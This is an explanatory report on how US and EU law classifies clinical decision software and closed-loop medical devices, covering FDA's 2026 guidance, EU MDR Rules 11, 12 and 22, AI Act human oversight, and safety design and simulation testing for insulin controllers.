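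The guidance gives companies no test for deciding when only one option is appropriate. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* suggests treating the output as a list that sometimes has only one item. On that reading, a tool that shows one of three appropriate drugs and hides the other two is still a regulated device.

The FDA also relaxed what makers should disclose under criterion 4. In 2022, it asked for a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations. It now asks for the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user, and gives logic or methods as a possible example. It also warns against overloading the doctor with information. That is sensible because doctors have little time to read between patients, but it also lets a maker reveal less about a complicated algorithm.

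### Urgent decisions and the level of automation

Under the 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed both criterion 3 and criterion 4. In 2026, the FDA dropped the general rule from criterion 3 but kept it in criterion 4, reasoning that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Within two days, National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reported that the text under criterion 3 still mentioned urgent decisions. The reissue on 29 January removed leftover wording of this kind.

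The result for companies is almost the same, because software that fails any one criterion is a device. But the new position is easier to defend. The statute does not mention urgency, but it requires that a professional be able to review the advice, which takes time. The move also keeps urgent tools out of the new policy on single recommendations, since that policy applies only to software that meets criterion 4.

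The FDA's best-known example is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to regulate this tool unless it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, in which case it is a device that the FDA intends to regulate. The table shows this pair with others from the guidance. The FDA uses its enforcement discretion not to regulate the first four tools in the left-hand column, and the statute itself excludes the last.

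| FDA does not intend to regulate | FDA regulates as a device | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Estimates risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | Urgency and data |
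| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Data |
| Ranks cancer drugs and identifies the supporting studies | Ranks depression treatments without the full studies | Whether the doctor can review the basis |

Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance leaves a large gap between 24 hours and the unspecified future. A prediction for the next week could fall on either side. Urgency is also only a rough guide to whether someone can check the advice. A doctor could check the four inputs to the cardiovascular tool in a minute or two, but might need days to understand a complicated prediction about next year.

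The FDA moved the level of automation in the same way. In 2022, it was a factor in deciding whether software supported a professional's judgement or replaced it (criterion 3). The FDA now considers it when deciding whether the professional can independently review the advice (criterion 4). The FDA does not define any levels, and automation alone does not decide the outcome in any of its examples. A program that fills in a prescription for the doctor to sign is presumably more automated than one that lists suitable drugs, but a company can't tell from the guidance how much that would matter.

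### Why software for patients gets no such exclusion

Criteria 3 and 4 refer to a "health care professional". The FDA therefore treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, even if the patient can refuse the advice and has plenty of time to consider it.

The insulin dose calculator is one of its examples. It fails criterion 3 because its user is a patient, and criterion 4 because the decision is time-critical. The patient still has to inject the insulin and could check the arithmetic by hand, but the calculator falls within the definition anyway.

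Congress gave no reason for the distinction in the statute. The likely reason is that the exclusion replaces the FDA's review of the software with a professional's review of each recommendation, which most patients aren't trained to do. Few could judge, for example, whether a validation study included enough people like them.

A professional licence is a crude measure of this ability. The FDA's definition of a health care professional covers anyone whom a state has licensed, registered or certified to provide care, including social workers and technologists. Someone who has dosed their own insulin for 20 years may be better than many of them at spotting a bad dose, but doesn't meet the definition.

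Not every patient app goes through FDA review, however. The statute excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Other FDA policies, such as *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), also apply to patient software, and the agency may choose not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk functions. Early drafts of the decision support guidance proposed not enforcing them for certain consumer tools, according to the law firm Covington, but the FDA left the proposal out in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026.

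### What the line means for a company

If software is outside the device definition, the FDA's device rules don't apply and its maker can sell it without FDA review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* lists the main rules as premarket review, labelling, registration of the company and its products, and manufacturing quality controls. If software meets the definition, its maker normally has to use a route to market such as a 510(k) or De Novo request, unless the FDA has exempted that type of device from review.

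A company can sell the long-range cardiovascular tool as soon as it thinks the tool is ready, but if it adds a 24-hour prediction, it may first have to gather evidence, apply to the FDA and wait for a decision. That gives it a reason to leave the feature out, or to avoid sensor data that would improve the predictions. National Law Review reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and others raised this concern about the 2022 rules, warning that developers might deliberately limit what their products can do to avoid the cost and uncertainty of regulation.

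The exclusion applies to each software function separately, so a product can be split into excluded and regulated functions. The FDA can't regulate an excluded function as a device just because it shares a product with a regulated one, but it may consider how the excluded function affects the regulated one.

Under the U.S. Code, the government can override this exclusion and regulate a software function as a device if it finds that use of the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the advice. It must also publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment before issuing a final order. The exclusion also doesn't cover software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class. So the statute considers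 the size of the possible harm, but mostly as a secondary check.

### A language model with good reasons for a wrong answer

Suppose a language model reads a patient's record and recommends an antibiotic to a doctor. It explains that the symptoms fit a urinary infection, the patient has no recorded allergy to the drug, and a guideline lists the drug as a first choice, but the recommendation is wrong. Has the doctor had a chance to independently review the basis for the recommendation?

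Whether a doctor can catch an error by checking the software's explanation depends on the mistake. If the explanation says that the patient's record lists no allergy when it does, the doctor can open the record and see that the explanation is false. But if every stated reason is true and the explanation leaves out that the patient's kidneys work too poorly for the drug, the doctor could check each reason and find nothing wrong. To catch this error, the doctor would have to think of checking the patient's kidney function without being prompted.

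In a simple program that applies a guideline, the rule shown on the screen can be the same rule that produced the recommendation. A language model generates its explanation just as it generates its answer, so the explanation may be a good argument for the answer without showing how the model reached it.

A stated rationale is therefore not enough for independent review. A better test is whether the doctor could review the recommendation without the model's explanation. They can if they still have the relevant facts about the patient, a note of what is missing, the guideline itself and enough time to reach their own decision. A doctor who has only the explanation is relying on the model. Links to sources help only if doctors use them critically, and the physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues often did not.

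The FDA's recommendations for criterion 4 partly meet this test, because they cover inputs, data and validation as well as reasons. But they suit a tool with one defined purpose. Hardian Health cites OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering product whose inputs and outputs are largely unconstrained. A doctor can ask about a particular patient and get a single diagnosis, so it is unclear whether the product is a device. The guidance doesn't resolve this, and mentions AI only in a list of possible methods. FDA (2026) has since asked for public comments on how to regulate generative AI devices.

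### Support for the changes, and warnings

Many of those who welcomed the new guidance had objected to the old one. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) describes the complaint that developers had to add artificial choices to their tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices* reports that some legal experts argued the FDA had exceeded its authority and was in effect regulating clinical practice. Senator Bill Cassidy said in 2024 that the rules departed from the Cures Act. *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, an article from the insurer Medmarc, reports no comparable backlash against the 2026 version.

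The complaint about artificial choices is a good one, because adding two poor options to a good one gives the doctor more to read and may not improve the decision. Cooley also criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004. The citation is weak, but newer experiments on doctors have found the same bias. The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues can't show whether a list of options protects against this bias, because the only list they tested was of treatments to avoid.

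The warnings mainly concern what will now reach patients without review. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses from tools that nobody has properly validated. They also find it unusual that the FDA made such changes without first asking for public comment.

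Goodman and Morgan expect that many generative AI tools could now reach clinics without the FDA sign-off they would probably have needed under the old policy. They argue that making outputs explainable and traceable is not enough, because researchers still don't know how much information an AI should give a doctor, or when. For instance, a long list of possible diagnoses might lead to unnecessary tests, while a short one might leave out the right diagnosis.

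How much the change matters depends on how many tools have only one appropriate answer to give, and nobody seems to have counted them. Covington and Cooley both consider the revision modest overall. The loosened disclosure advice may matter more than the policy on single recommendations, because it affects every tool that relies on criterion 4, including those whose workings are hardest to explain.

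## How EU law classes advice and closed-loop treatment

In the EU, software that analyses a patient's data for a medical purpose is generally a medical device, even if it only advises a specialist. EU law has no counterpart to the American exclusion for software whose advice a professional can check. A device's class depends on the 22 rules in Annex VIII of the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745, or MDR). Rule 11 covers software, Rule 12 covers devices that administer medicines, and Rule 22 covers treatment devices with a built-in diagnosis. If more than one rule fits a product, the strictest applies.

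The rules are short, so manufacturers look for worked examples in the 2021 *Guidance on classification of medical devices* (MDCG 2021-24). It was issued by the Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of representatives of the member states. The guidance isn't legally binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what a rule means.

### Rule 11 and the harm from a wrong decision

Rule 11 is the EU's main rule for advisory functions. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa unless those decisions could cause serious harm. It is in class IIb if they could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Monitoring software is in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software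 is in class I.

This wording does not lower the class of software when a doctor reads its advice first. One of the guidance's examples is software that analyses images of patients with acute stroke to help doctors choose a treatment. It is in class III, the highest, even though a doctor makes the choice.

In the EU, software that ranks chemotherapy options for people with a BRCA gene mutation is only in class IIa, but a notified body still has to assess it. The FDA does not regulate a similar tool if it identifies the supporting studies.

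The chemotherapy example is hard to reconcile with the rule, because a wrong choice of cancer drug can kill. The guidance gives no reason for class IIa, though it lists the patients, the setting and the decisions that might follow as factors for manufacturers to consider. Perhaps the group assumed that a cancer specialist has days to think about a list of known options, while a stroke team has minutes. If so, the chance to check the advice does affect the class, but through the examples rather than the text of the rule.

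The guidance also assigns class IIb to an app that detects abnormal heartbeats and informs a physician, and to software that diagnoses depression from a symptom score. An app that estimates fertile days for couples trying to conceive is in class I, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that Rule 11 leaves virtually no medical software in that class. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, warns that the rule could further weaken Europe's capacity to innovate.

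### Rules 12 and 22: machines that treat

Rule 12 puts powered devices that administer medicines in class IIa, or in class IIb if they do so in a potentially hazardous way, judged by the substance, the part of the body and the method. Feeding pumps are in class IIa, while infusion pumps and anaesthesia machines are in class IIb.

A company probably can't get a lower class for its pump by adding dose limits and alarms, even though those safeguards make it reasonable to let a machine act alone. Rule 9, on devices that deliver energy, also uses the phrase "potentially hazardous", and there the Medical Device Coordination Group explains that the hazard depends on the type of technology and its intended use, regardless of the maker's safety measures.

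Rule 22 puts a powered treatment device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device". The rule's examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. The guidance adds automated insulin delivery, infusion pumps that adapt to their own sensors, and brain stimulators that adjust themselves. Under the guidance, the diagnostic function may also be in a separate external part, so a company can't avoid the rule by housing the sensor separately from the pump.

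### Four diabetes products

The guidance directly supports the classes below for the pump and the closed loop, but the classes for the display and the calculator are an interpretation of the rules.

Software that only stores or shows glucose readings is generally not a device, although the sensor that takes them is. The guidance compares such software to a diary for recording insulin doses, which becomes a device if it analyses the data or alters the treatment. Software that also monitors the readings, for example to warn of low glucose, is in class IIa or IIb. The guidance doesn't include glucose among its examples of vital signs, such as breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, but the list isn't exhaustive. Since low glucose is an immediate danger, class IIb seems to fit software with low-glucose alarms better.

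A dose calculator informs a treatment decision, so Rule 11 applies. A wrong dose can kill, so read literally, the rule puts the calculator in class III. But the chemotherapy example suggests that regulators don't read the rule so literally, so class IIb is also plausible. Both arguments apply even though the person does the injecting.

An ordinary insulin pump delivers insulin at rates its user has programmed. It is in class IIb under Rule 12 because it is an infusion pump for a dangerous drug.

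Rule 22 puts closed-loop systems in class III. A hybrid loop, whose user still announces meals, is presumably in class III too, because the rule only requires that the sensor readings significantly determine the treatment. If so, removing the meal announcement would not change the class. The FDA, by contrast, has moved some insulin controllers down to class II.

| Product | What the person does | Main rule | EU class |
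|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose display | Interprets the reading, decides and injects | Rule 11 | Not a device if it only shows data, otherwise IIa or IIb |
| Dose calculator | Checks the suggested dose and injects | Rule 11 | IIb, or III on a literal reading |
| Ordinary pump | Decides the doses and programs the pump | Rule 12 | IIb |
| Closed loop | Announces meals, or nothing | Rule 22 | III |

Under the EU rules, the pump and the calculator can both be in class IIb, although the pump acts without deciding anything and the calculator suggests a decision without acting. A device that decides and acts is in class III. A grade based only on the human step would instead rank the pump above the calculator.

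### What each class requires

Manufacturers of devices in every class must meet the same general safety and performance requirements, report serious incidents and carry out a clinical evaluation, which is a review of the clinical evidence for the device. That evidence doesn't have to come from a new study, but class III devices must normally undergo a clinical investigation, which is a study of the device in people.

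| Class | Assessment before sale | Clinical evidence | Safety reports after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Manufacturer certifies most devices itself | Clinical evaluation | Available to authorities on request |
| IIa | Notified body checks the quality system and a sample of technical files | Clinical evaluation | Updated at least every two years |
| IIb | As for IIa, with closer sampling | Clinical evaluation | Updated at least every year |
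| III | Notified body checks the technical file of every device | Clinical evaluation and normally a clinical investigation | Updated at least every year |

If a company's dose calculator could be in either class IIb or class III, the biggest difference is therefore likely to be the clinical investigation. But a manufacturer may not need a new investigation in some cases, such as when it has modified its own existing device or can show that its product is equivalent to one already on the market.

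For some devices, the notified body must also send its report on the clinical evidence to an independent expert panel for review. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, this applies to class III implants and to class IIb devices that administer medicines. A closed loop worn outside the body is in neither group. So an ordinary insulin pump can get an expert review that a closed loop does not, unless the notified body assesses the loop's pump as a separate class IIb device. This difference has no obvious safety reason.

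### The bystander's button

A defibrillator gives an electric shock to a heart that has stopped pumping because its rhythm is chaotic. With a manual model, a trained person reads the heart trace and decides whether to give a shock. A fully automatic model analyses the rhythm and delivers the shock itself. A semi-automatic model analyses the rhythm but prompts whoever is there to press a button to deliver the shock.

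A semi-automatic defibrillator gives a shock only if someone presses the button, so it has a human step that the fully automatic model lacks. It is at the fifth level of the ten-level scale of automation, where the machine acts if the user approves.

The guidance nevertheless puts both in class III. External defibrillators without a diagnostic function are in class IIb. An external defibrillator is therefore in the higher class if it makes the diagnosis, whether a person or the machine presses the button.

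This makes sense, because a bystander in a railway station can't read a heart rhythm and has no time to learn. In the checking model, their catch rate for a wrong diagnosis is close to zero, and if they refuse to press the button, they will usually be refusing good advice. The button is still useful because it lets the bystander make sure nobody is touching the patient before the shock, but this doesn't correct a wrong diagnosis.

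The classification is clearer than the legal argument for it. Rule 22 names automated external defibrillators, but semi-automatic ones are added only in the guidance. The guidance also describes a built-in diagnostic function as one that continuously adjusts a therapy, which fits a closed-loop insulin system better than a defibrillator that gives single shocks. A manufacturer could in theory challenge the classification in court.

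Regulators can therefore disregard a human step that involves no judgement. The EU Court of Justice has reasoned similarly about credit scores on which lenders rely heavily. Suppose an insulin pump reads a glucose sensor, calculates a correction dose and waits for its user to press "deliver". By the reasoning for defibrillators, it could well be in class III. Its user is better placed to judge than the bystander using a defibrillator, though, because they may know they are about to go for a run and refuse the dose. Neither Rule 22 nor its guidance specifies how much judgement a person has to contribute before the step counts.

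The approach also has a gap. Someone who injects whatever dose their calculator shows adds no more judgement than the bystander. But Rule 22 doesn't apply to the calculator and syringe together, because the calculator doesn't deliver treatment and the syringe isn't a powered device.

### The Commission's proposal of December 2025

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a broad simplification of the device rules, COM(2025) 1023. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that the current rules have made devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost, and that some innovative and niche devices have become harder to get. It estimates savings of more than €3 billion a year. The Commission did no formal impact assessment, saying one was neither necessary nor appropriate given the timing.

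The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would rewrite Rule 11 so that software starts in class I instead of IIa. Software would then move up depending on how serious the patient's situation is and whether it merely "informs" clinical management or "drives" it. The table shows what the drafters probably intend.

| Role of the software's output | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
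|---|---|---|---|
| Goes further than driving management, for example by making the diagnosis | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives clinical management | IIb | IIa | I |
| Informs clinical management | IIa | IIa | I |

The right-hand column is uncertain. Taken literally, the draft puts all software for non-serious situations in class IIa, which would leave almost nothing in class I. That would largely defeat the Commission's aim, as reported by RAPS, of matching classes to clinical risk and not classing software too high.

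The proposal would change the principle behind Rule 11, which now classes software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Under the proposal, software could get a lower class because it leaves more of the decision to a person. This resembles the FDA's concern about output that directs action, but the new Rule 11 doesn't require, as the FDA does, that a professional be able to review the basis for the advice.

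Much would depend on the verbs "drive" and "inform", which are undefined. The stroke software, now in class III, might stay there if it makes the diagnosis, drop to IIb if it drives the doctor's next step, or drop to IIa if it only informs the doctor. Since the class depends on the purpose the manufacturer declares, companies would have a reason to describe their products as informing. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, a position paper from a European trade association, calls "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" too open to interpretation and proposes other wording. The experiments on automation bias also show that advice that nominally only informs can still decide the outcome.

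A dose calculator gives a specific dose for immediate use, so it would probably count as driving treatment. It would then be in class IIb if insulin dosing is a critical situation and in class IIa if it is a serious one. The proposal does not change Rules 12 and 22, so the pump would stay in class IIb and the closed loop in class III. The difference in regulatory burden between advising on insulin and delivering it automatically could therefore grow, which would give companies another reason to leave the injection to the patient.

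The assessments would also become less demanding. Expert panels would review only class III implants unless the Commission added other types of device, so ordinary insulin pumps would lose that review. For classes IIa and IIb, the notified body would check the technical file of one representative device, which might cover a manufacturer's entire range. Certificates would no longer expire after a maximum of five years, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead. A manufacturer could agree a plan for future changes with its notified body and then make those changes without giving notice each time. That would suit frequently updated software, but the notified body would have to judge in advance which changes are safe.

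None of this is law yet. In July 2026, the International Diabetes Federation's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* reported that Oliver Schenk, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, had published a draft report and that the member states were examining the proposal in the Council. Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026, and Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the committee has adopted its position. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, responded that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money as notified bodies, so it has an interest in the outcome. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, and most of the changes would apply six months after it enters into force.

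### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, setting and level of autonomy.

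Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a human step between advice and action, so it may be enough for a person to monitor a closed loop and be able to stop it, even if they never approve a dose. But a person can't oversee an insulin pump while asleep, so a manufacturer would have to rely on alarms and automatic limits for much of the night. The article is also unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that people can stay aware of the bias and sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

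A medical device that is itself an AI system, or has one as a safety component, falls into the high-risk category if a notified body has to assess the device. This covers most AI software in class IIa or above. An insulin algorithm counts only if it meets the Act's definition of AI, which a fixed formula written by engineers may not. Software that dropped to class I under the new Rule 11 would usually leave the high-risk category as well.

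Under the original Act, manufacturers don't have to comply with Article 14 for medical devices until 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would allow a delay until 2 August 2028. Gleiss Lutz, citing a Council press release of 7 May 2026, described the package's formal adoption as still pending.

Article 14 might also stop applying to devices directly. The MDR is currently in Section A of the Act's Annex I, which lists the product laws under which the high-risk requirements apply in full. COM(2025) 1023 would move it to Section B, where they apply mainly through each sector's own rules. The move would take effect as soon as the new regulation entered into force. In the separate Omnibus negotiations, Parliament proposed moving every Section A law to Section B, according to an April paper from the Council of the EU (2026).

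*Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the device industry association MedTech Europe, supports Parliament's approach. It argues that human oversight and the other safeguards would stay intact, and that the notified bodies already responsible for medical devices would check them. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants to keep the current arrangement. It notes that Article 8(2) already provides for simplification for medical devices, and that the Commission has published guidance on how the two laws fit together.

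The industry's assurance is correct only if lawmakers add equivalent duties to the device rules. The MDR already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, but it has no explicit counterpart to the provisions in Article 14 of the AI Act on automation bias and on overriding the system's output.

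## What a closed-loop device must have in place of the person

Inspectors look closely at a closed-loop device because it is in a strict legal class. Since nobody checks each dose, engineers also have to build safety into the sensor, the pump and above all the controller, the software that turns readings into doses.

### One cycle of an insulin controller

An insulin controller repeats the same routine about every five minutes. Suppose its target is 100 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers the user's glucose by 50 mg/dL (the correction factor), and the user isn't eating. With invented numbers, one cycle might go like this:

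1. The sensor reads 190 mg/dL.
2. The controller estimates that 0.8 units from earlier doses are still active.
3. It forecasts where glucose will settle without more insulin: 190 − 0.8 × 50 = 150 mg/dL.
4. It calculates a dose: (150 − 100) ÷ 50 = 1 unit.
5. It applies its limits. If the most it may give in one cycle is 0.2 units, the dose falls to 0.2.
6. The pump delivers 0.2 units, and the controller adds them to the active insulin.
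7. Five minutes later, the sensor takes another reading.

If that reading is also 190, about 1 unit is now active, so the forecast falls to 140 and the calculated dose falls to 0.8 units. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022) describes the same basic sequence, in which the software estimates glucose and active insulin before it calculates the next delivery rate.

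The estimate of active insulin matters because readings barely change in the first minutes after a dose. While the reading stayed at 190, a controller without this estimate would calculate (190 − 100) ÷ 50 = 1.8 units in every cycle and, with no limit, deliver 21.6 units in an hour. No sensor measures active insulin, so the controller estimates it from its own record of doses. The estimate is wrong if the user injects insulin by hand and doesn't enter it.

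### Two ways to calculate the dose

Most insulin controllers use something more elaborate than the sum in step 4. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds three terms to the background rate:

insulin rate = background rate + Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error + Kd × rate of change

The error is the reading minus the target. The proportional term gives more insulin the further glucose is above the target, and the integral term gives more the longer it stays there. Because of the derivative term, a reading of 150 gets more insulin if glucose is rising than if it is falling. Engineers choose the three constants (Kp, Ki and Kd). The basic formula ignores active insulin, so designers have to account for it separately. Otherwise, the error that builds up after a large meal can keep insulin delivery high after glucose starts falling.

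A model predictive controller uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose over the next few hours for many possible series of doses. It picks the series with the lowest cost:

cost = sum of (forecast glucose − target)² + λ × sum of (dose − background dose)²

A larger λ makes the controller more cautious by penalizing departures from the background dose more heavily. The controller delivers only the first dose in the series, then repeats the calculation with the next reading. It can also enforce dose limits by excluding any series that breaks them.

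The forecast is only as good as the model. One of the models that Zhou and colleagues use describes glucose like this:

change in glucose per minute = output from the body's own stores + glucose from meals − (baseline uptake + insulin effect) × glucose

Three more equations model the delays as insulin moves from the skin to the blood and then takes effect. The constants differ between patients and can change with illness, exercise or time of day. A PID controller doesn't need such a model, but it mostly reacts to what has already happened.

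### When the sensor is wrong

Suppose someone's glucose is really 100 mg/dL, exactly on target, but the sensor reads 180. If no insulin is active and the controller gives the full correction:

dose = (180 − 100) ÷ 50 = 1.6 units

The controller's arithmetic was correct, but in theory 1.6 units of insulin would lower glucose by 80 mg/dL, from 100 to 20, which is dangerously low.

A person with a meter might well prevent this. If they pricked a finger before injecting, they would see 100 and take no insulin. Even without a meter, they might doubt a reading of 180 if they hadn't eaten for five hours. But the human step is not enough by itself, because someone who trusts the sensor and injects the 1.6 units has the same low as the user of the closed loop. The person is useful here because they can get a second source of information, which is what provides the protection.

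Without a person, the simplest protection is a cap on each dose. If the cap is 0.2 units per cycle, a single false reading lowers glucose by only 10 mg/dL. If the sensor stays stuck at 180, though, the controller reaches 1.6 units after eight cycles, and gives more as that insulin wears off. A limit on the total works better against a lasting fault. If the controller may give no more than 0.5 units above the background rate in four hours, glucose falls to about 75 in that time. But the same limit brings a user whose glucose really is 180 down only to about 155.

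Another protection is predicted-low suspension, in which the pump stops delivering insulin when forecast glucose falls below a threshold such as 70 mg/dL. This helps if the sensor recovers and shows glucose dropping, because glucose from the liver can then offset some of the drop. Suspension can't remove insulin already under the skin. It also relies on the sensor that caused the problem, so it does nothing while the reading is stuck at 180 mg/dL.

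Signal checks let the controller reject implausible readings. A jump from 100 to 180 mg/dL in five minutes is a rise of 16 mg/dL per minute, and glucose rarely changes by more than a few mg/dL per minute. But a sensor that drifts upwards by 10 mg/dL an hour will be off by the same 80 mg/dL after eight hours, without any suspicious jump.

The controller can also check whether glucose falls after it has given insulin. If glucose doesn't fall, something is wrong, but the fault may not be in the sensor. Zhou and colleagues point out that when the tubing under the skin fails, glucose rises even though the pump is delivering more insulin. The user then needs more insulin, whereas a user whose sensor reads falsely high needs less. The readings alone may not be enough to tell the two faults apart, so the sensible response is for the controller to stop increasing the dose and request a finger-prick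 test.

The fall to 20 mg/dL is a worst case. Insulin acts over several hours, so the user may feel the low coming and eat something. In the equation above, insulin removes glucose in proportion to how much there is, so each unit removes less as glucose falls. The body also releases stored glucose in response to a low, and an error of 80 mg/dL is unusually large for a modern sensor. But the example leaves out exercise and the sensor's lag behind blood glucose, both of which can make a low worse.

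Device faults in general are common. Zhou and colleagues counted 48 US recalls of glucose monitors and 44 of insulin pumps from 2012 to 2021, covering 7.7 million products in total. They also found about 2.7 million adverse event reports, although a report doesn't establish that the device caused the harm.

### The FDA's guidance and the international standard

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends what manufacturers should build, test and include in an application. The guidance is nonbinding and covers devices such as ventilators and anaesthesia machines as well as insulin systems. It draws heavily on the international standard IEC 60601-1-10, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020). The table matches some of FDA's recommendations to the four uses of a human step.

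| What the person contributed | What the FDA recommends for the device |
|---|---|
| Checking for wrong doses | Limits on single and total doses, and detection of sensor faults |
| Knowing about meals and other changes | Tests showing that the device copes with such disturbances |
| Delay | Limits on how fast delivery can change |
| Someone to answer for the result | A log of readings, doses, changes of mode and interventions |

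The log is only a partial replacement. It helps investigators find out what happened, but it doesn't settle who should answer for it.

For the control design, manufacturers should show how quickly the device reaches its target, how far it overshoots and whether it remains stable, both across different patients and in one patient whose response changes over time. They should also explain how the device departs from ordinary care, for example if a doctor would assess the whole patient but the controller uses a single measurement. Even a rule taken from clinical practice may need new evidence. If a study tested a dosing table that staff applied once an hour, the result might not hold for software that applies it more often.

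The FDA notes that a sensor can be accurate enough to use alone but not accurate enough for a closed loop. The closed loop needs a more accurate sensor because it has no person to ignore an odd reading. Manufacturers should therefore test for noise, drift, delay and missing data, and describe what the controller does in each case. The recommended limit on total delivery also includes any drug that the body has not yet responded to. For insulin, this is the active insulin in step 2.

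A closed loop can hide a patient's decline from the alarms, because it keeps the measured value normal by steadily changing the treatment. Suppose an infection raises someone's need for insulin. The controller delivers more, glucose stays near 120, and the high-glucose alarm never sounds. The FDA recommends that the device also show how much treatment it is delivering, with alarms if necessary, and warn the user when it is close to its limits.

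However, a device can raise too many alarms. Suppose a signal check wrongly flags one good reading in 500, and the sensor has a serious fault once every ten weeks. At 288 readings a day, the user gets about 40 false alarms for each real one and may start to ignore alarms, just as people approve an agent's requests without reading them.

The IEC standard is stricter in form, because anyone who claims to comply must meet its requirements. It requires the device to display and log its target, its output, the value it is controlling and any other patient measurement it uses. According to the Johner Institute's summary, it also requires alarms where the device needs a fallback, limits on output where necessary, and an analysis of normal and worst-case behaviour. The EU had harmonised the standard under its old device directives but, according to the institute, not yet under the MDR.

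The standard's definition of a physiologic closed-loop controller also depends on a human step. A pump that stops a sedative when the patient's blood oxygen drops too low counts as one if it also restarts the drug by itself, but not if a person must restart it. This distinction is reasonable because a device that can only stop the drug has fewer ways to cause an overdose, though stopping can also be dangerous if the patient needs the drug.

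Neither document determines a device's legal class. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation for developers, FDA official Agler (2026) warns that a class II device may need premarket approval once it has autonomous functions.

### Tests on simulated patients

Ordinary software tests are not enough for these devices, because the result depends on the patient's body as well as the code. The IEC warns that classical software validation methods may not ensure acceptable risk under all clinical conditions. Testing a faulty sensor overnight on hundreds of people would be unethical, so manufacturers use simulated patients, which are sets of equations like the one above.

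The FDA accepts that such tests can supplement or provide an alternative to animal and clinical studies, but it wants evidence that the simulated patients are realistic. Manufacturers should compare the model's predictions with data not used to build it, and explain what the model leaves out. The FDA also expects that the model used to test a controller will generally differ from the one used to design it. Otherwise, the test could repeat the designer's mistakes, because a controller will do well on a patient who behaves exactly as it predicts. Tests can be entirely virtual, or they can connect the real pump and controller to a simulated body, which can also reveal hardware faults and delays.

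Zhou and colleagues built an open test system with two patient simulators, one of which, UVA-Padova, the FDA accepts for preclinical testing. They could insert faults into the controller's inputs and outputs, and generated 25 years of data for 20 patient profiles. In simulation, one algorithm kept glucose in a safe range 93% of the time and another 79%. In the six-month clinical trial they used for comparison, the 168 participants were in that range 66% of the time. Better algorithms may explain some of that gap, but real people miscount carbohydrates, go running and forget to change their tubing, so the simulated figures are probably too optimistic. Simulation is more convincing for finding dangerous failures than for measuring everyday benefit.

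### Handing control back

When a closed-loop device detects a fault it can't handle, it enters its fallback. An insulin system that loses its sensor might return to a fixed background rate. Stopping would not be safe for long, because someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. Continuing at the latest rate could also be dangerous if the controller had just raised it to correct high blood sugar. The fixed rate is a compromise, and the person has to make any further adjustments.

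The FDA recommends that the device show why it changed mode, how much drug it has delivered and how the user can fix the problem. Manufacturers should allow for the user's reaction time and verify that users can do what the fallback requires. When the automatic mode resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime, so that a manual injection counts towards the active insulin.

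If the instructions rely on the user to recognise a danger and intervene, the FDA recommends that manufacturers also provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. It therefore recommends better evidence about a backup user than about the professional who is supposed to check every recommendation from excluded advisory software.

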